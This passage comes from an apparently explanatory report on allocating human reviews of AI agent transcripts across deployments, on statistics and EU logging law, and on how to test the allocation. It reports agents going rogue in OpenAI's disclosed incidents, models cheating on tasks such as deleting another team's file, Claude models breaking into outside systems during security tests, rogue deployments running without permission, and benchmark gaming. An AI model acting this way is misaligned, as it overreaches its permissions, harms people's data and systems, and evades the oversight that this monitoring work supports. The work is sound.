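In the example, research agents produce less than 1% of the traffic but get about half the reviews. Real companies may have similar reasons to favour internal deployments. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of misaligned models unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use.

Evidence about internal use is also hard to get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of that document for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for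 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For a review budget, this means that the internal rate is more uncertain than the company's figures imply, and that the estimate may not hold for the next, more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues, however, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

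Outsiders often have less information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A company could publish how many reviews each type of deployment receives without revealing much competitively sensitive information, and outsiders could then at least check for gross misallocation.

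#### Published incidents

OpenAI has begun to publish cases in which its agents misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework, from September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet months passed before it discovered or disclosed them.

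These cases can help a team set the stakes, for instance by giving more weight to agents that can reach medical records. The team can't use them to estimate incident rates, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks the agents carried out or how many similar cases the company missed. Nineteen incidents in ten million tasks would justify a very different budget from nineteen in a hundred thousand.

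#### Differences between models

A team can get a rough starting value for a new model from outside tests. The security company Gray Swan launched one such test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

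OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company that replaced the first with the second would have almost 80 times as much cheating, but Neyman's rule would raise the deployment's weight only 5.4 times. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, and its Gemini 4 Neon, which appears in the tracker six days later, cheated in 8.0%.

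Small differences in this ranking mean little. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% could come almost entirely from one weakness, which might be irrelevant to one company and serious for another. Training can also distort test results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan reduces this problem by keeping its test items private, but its scores are still better used as a first guess for a pilot than as a substitute for one.

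### Deployments without records

Neyman's rule can only divide reviews among deployments that the team knows about and has records of. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while preparing transcripts for METR.

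More reviews of the original 141,000 transcripts would never have found it, so a team should check its list of deployments against a source it didn't compile, such as billing records or the log of which machines ran a model.

Some agents might be missing from any list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term *rogue deployment* for agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time but could not have made them highly robust. A review scheme cannot select agents that are missing from its list, so companies would have to look for rogue deployments through computer security.

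More often, the team knows about a deployment but has no transcripts, for example because a customer's contract requires the company to delete them. Suppose this applies to a quarter of the coding traffic in the example, or 25,000 interactions. If the harmful share there could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the harm could be from 1,250 to 12,500 units. That range is wider than the standard error of the whole estimate, and reviewing other customers' transcripts narrows it only if the unrecorded customers resemble them. The company could instead score the conversations as they happen and keep only the counts, ask some customers to allow reviews, or run similar tasks itself.

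#### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires records for some of these systems but not for most chatbots and coding agents. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

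The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or other technical access, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also document and report serious incidents. None of this requires a company to keep every transcript, and EU privacy law limits how long companies may store personal data.

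Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. A company could argue that the exemption covers internal agents running on unreleased models. If so, the law would require the fewest records for the deployment that gets the most reviews in the example.

### How to test the division

A monitoring team can test its choices with the equivalent of a data-denial experiment, which compares forecasts made with and without certain observations. Each month, it would:

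1. Write down how many harmful incidents it expects from each deployment over the next three months, using only what it knew before the new reviews.
2. Draw one set of 1,000 reviews by its targeting rule and another 1,000 uniformly from all traffic, and mix them so that reviewers don't know which set a transcript belongs to.
3. Update the forecast once with the targeted set and once with the random set.
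4. Score all three forecasts when the later incidents are known.

A forecast of $\lambda$ incidents can be scored against the number $k$ that actually occur with

$$\text{score} = k\ln\lambda - \lambda$$

This score is highest on average when $\lambda$ is the true expected number of incidents, so it rewards honest forecasts. If the targeted reviews lead to a forecast of 10 incidents, the random reviews lead to a forecast of 5, and 8 occur, the targeted forecast scores 8.4 and the random one 7.9. The team should keep the two sets of forecasts separate all year, as in a cycled experiment.

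Uniform sampling is an easy baseline to beat because it divides the budget by traffic, which did very badly in the example. The team should also test against an equal split, which is harder to beat. ECMWF likewise compared its daily targets with both a fixed target and random areas of ocean.

The incidents used for scoring must come from sources that neither set of reviews influences, such as customer complaints and security logs. If the team counted harmful cases that its targeted reviewers had found, the targeting would help confirm the forecasts that guided it. Some incidents take months to surface, as the fourth Anthropic case did, so the team should rescore old forecasts from time to time.

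When a review reveals a fault, engineers will fix it, so the incidents it would have caused never happen and a forecast that correctly predicted them looks too high. Weather forecasters don't have this problem. A company could avoid it by replaying old records. It could give reviewers its transcripts from April, hide everything later, and score their forecasts against incidents in May and June. OpenAI's published cases cluster in those two months, though its reviewers would have to be people who hadn't heard about those cases.

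#### How many cases the test needs

The number of independent comparisons needed depends on how often the targeted forecast beats the competing one. The table shows roughly how many give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

| Share of comparisons that targeting wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |

A team can use a live test to identify a bad division of the budget, but can't realistically use one to choose between two good divisions. In the example, Neyman's rule would give a better estimate of the total harm than the split by traffic about nine times in ten. A year of monthly comparisons could show this if the team could measure the true total well. Neyman's rule would give a better estimate than the equal split only about 53% of the time, so the team would need some 1,600 comparisons for a clear answer,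 which would take more than 130 years at one a month.

To compare good ways to divide the budget, the team can review a large random sample from each deployment once, treat the results as the truth, and use them to simulate thousands of smaller reviews under each division, much as Henderson and colleagues did with tax audits. This measures sampling error precisely for those transcripts, but it can't show whether the estimate predicts next month's incidents.

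The number of later incidents depends partly on luck, so the team also needs enough incidents to tell two forecasts apart. If one forecast is one and a half times the other, they need to be about 40 and 60 incidents to give the same four-in-five chance of success. If one is double the other, 11 and 22 are enough, but a difference of only a fifth takes more than 200 incidents. The team should count several incidents caused by the same fault as one.

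OpenAI's 19 published cases would be enough to separate forecasts that differ by a factor of two if they were a complete count from one deployment, but they are not. The requirement is harder to meet for severe incidents alone, because at the 3.4% share found among user reports, 40 severe incidents correspond to about 1,200 reports of all kinds.
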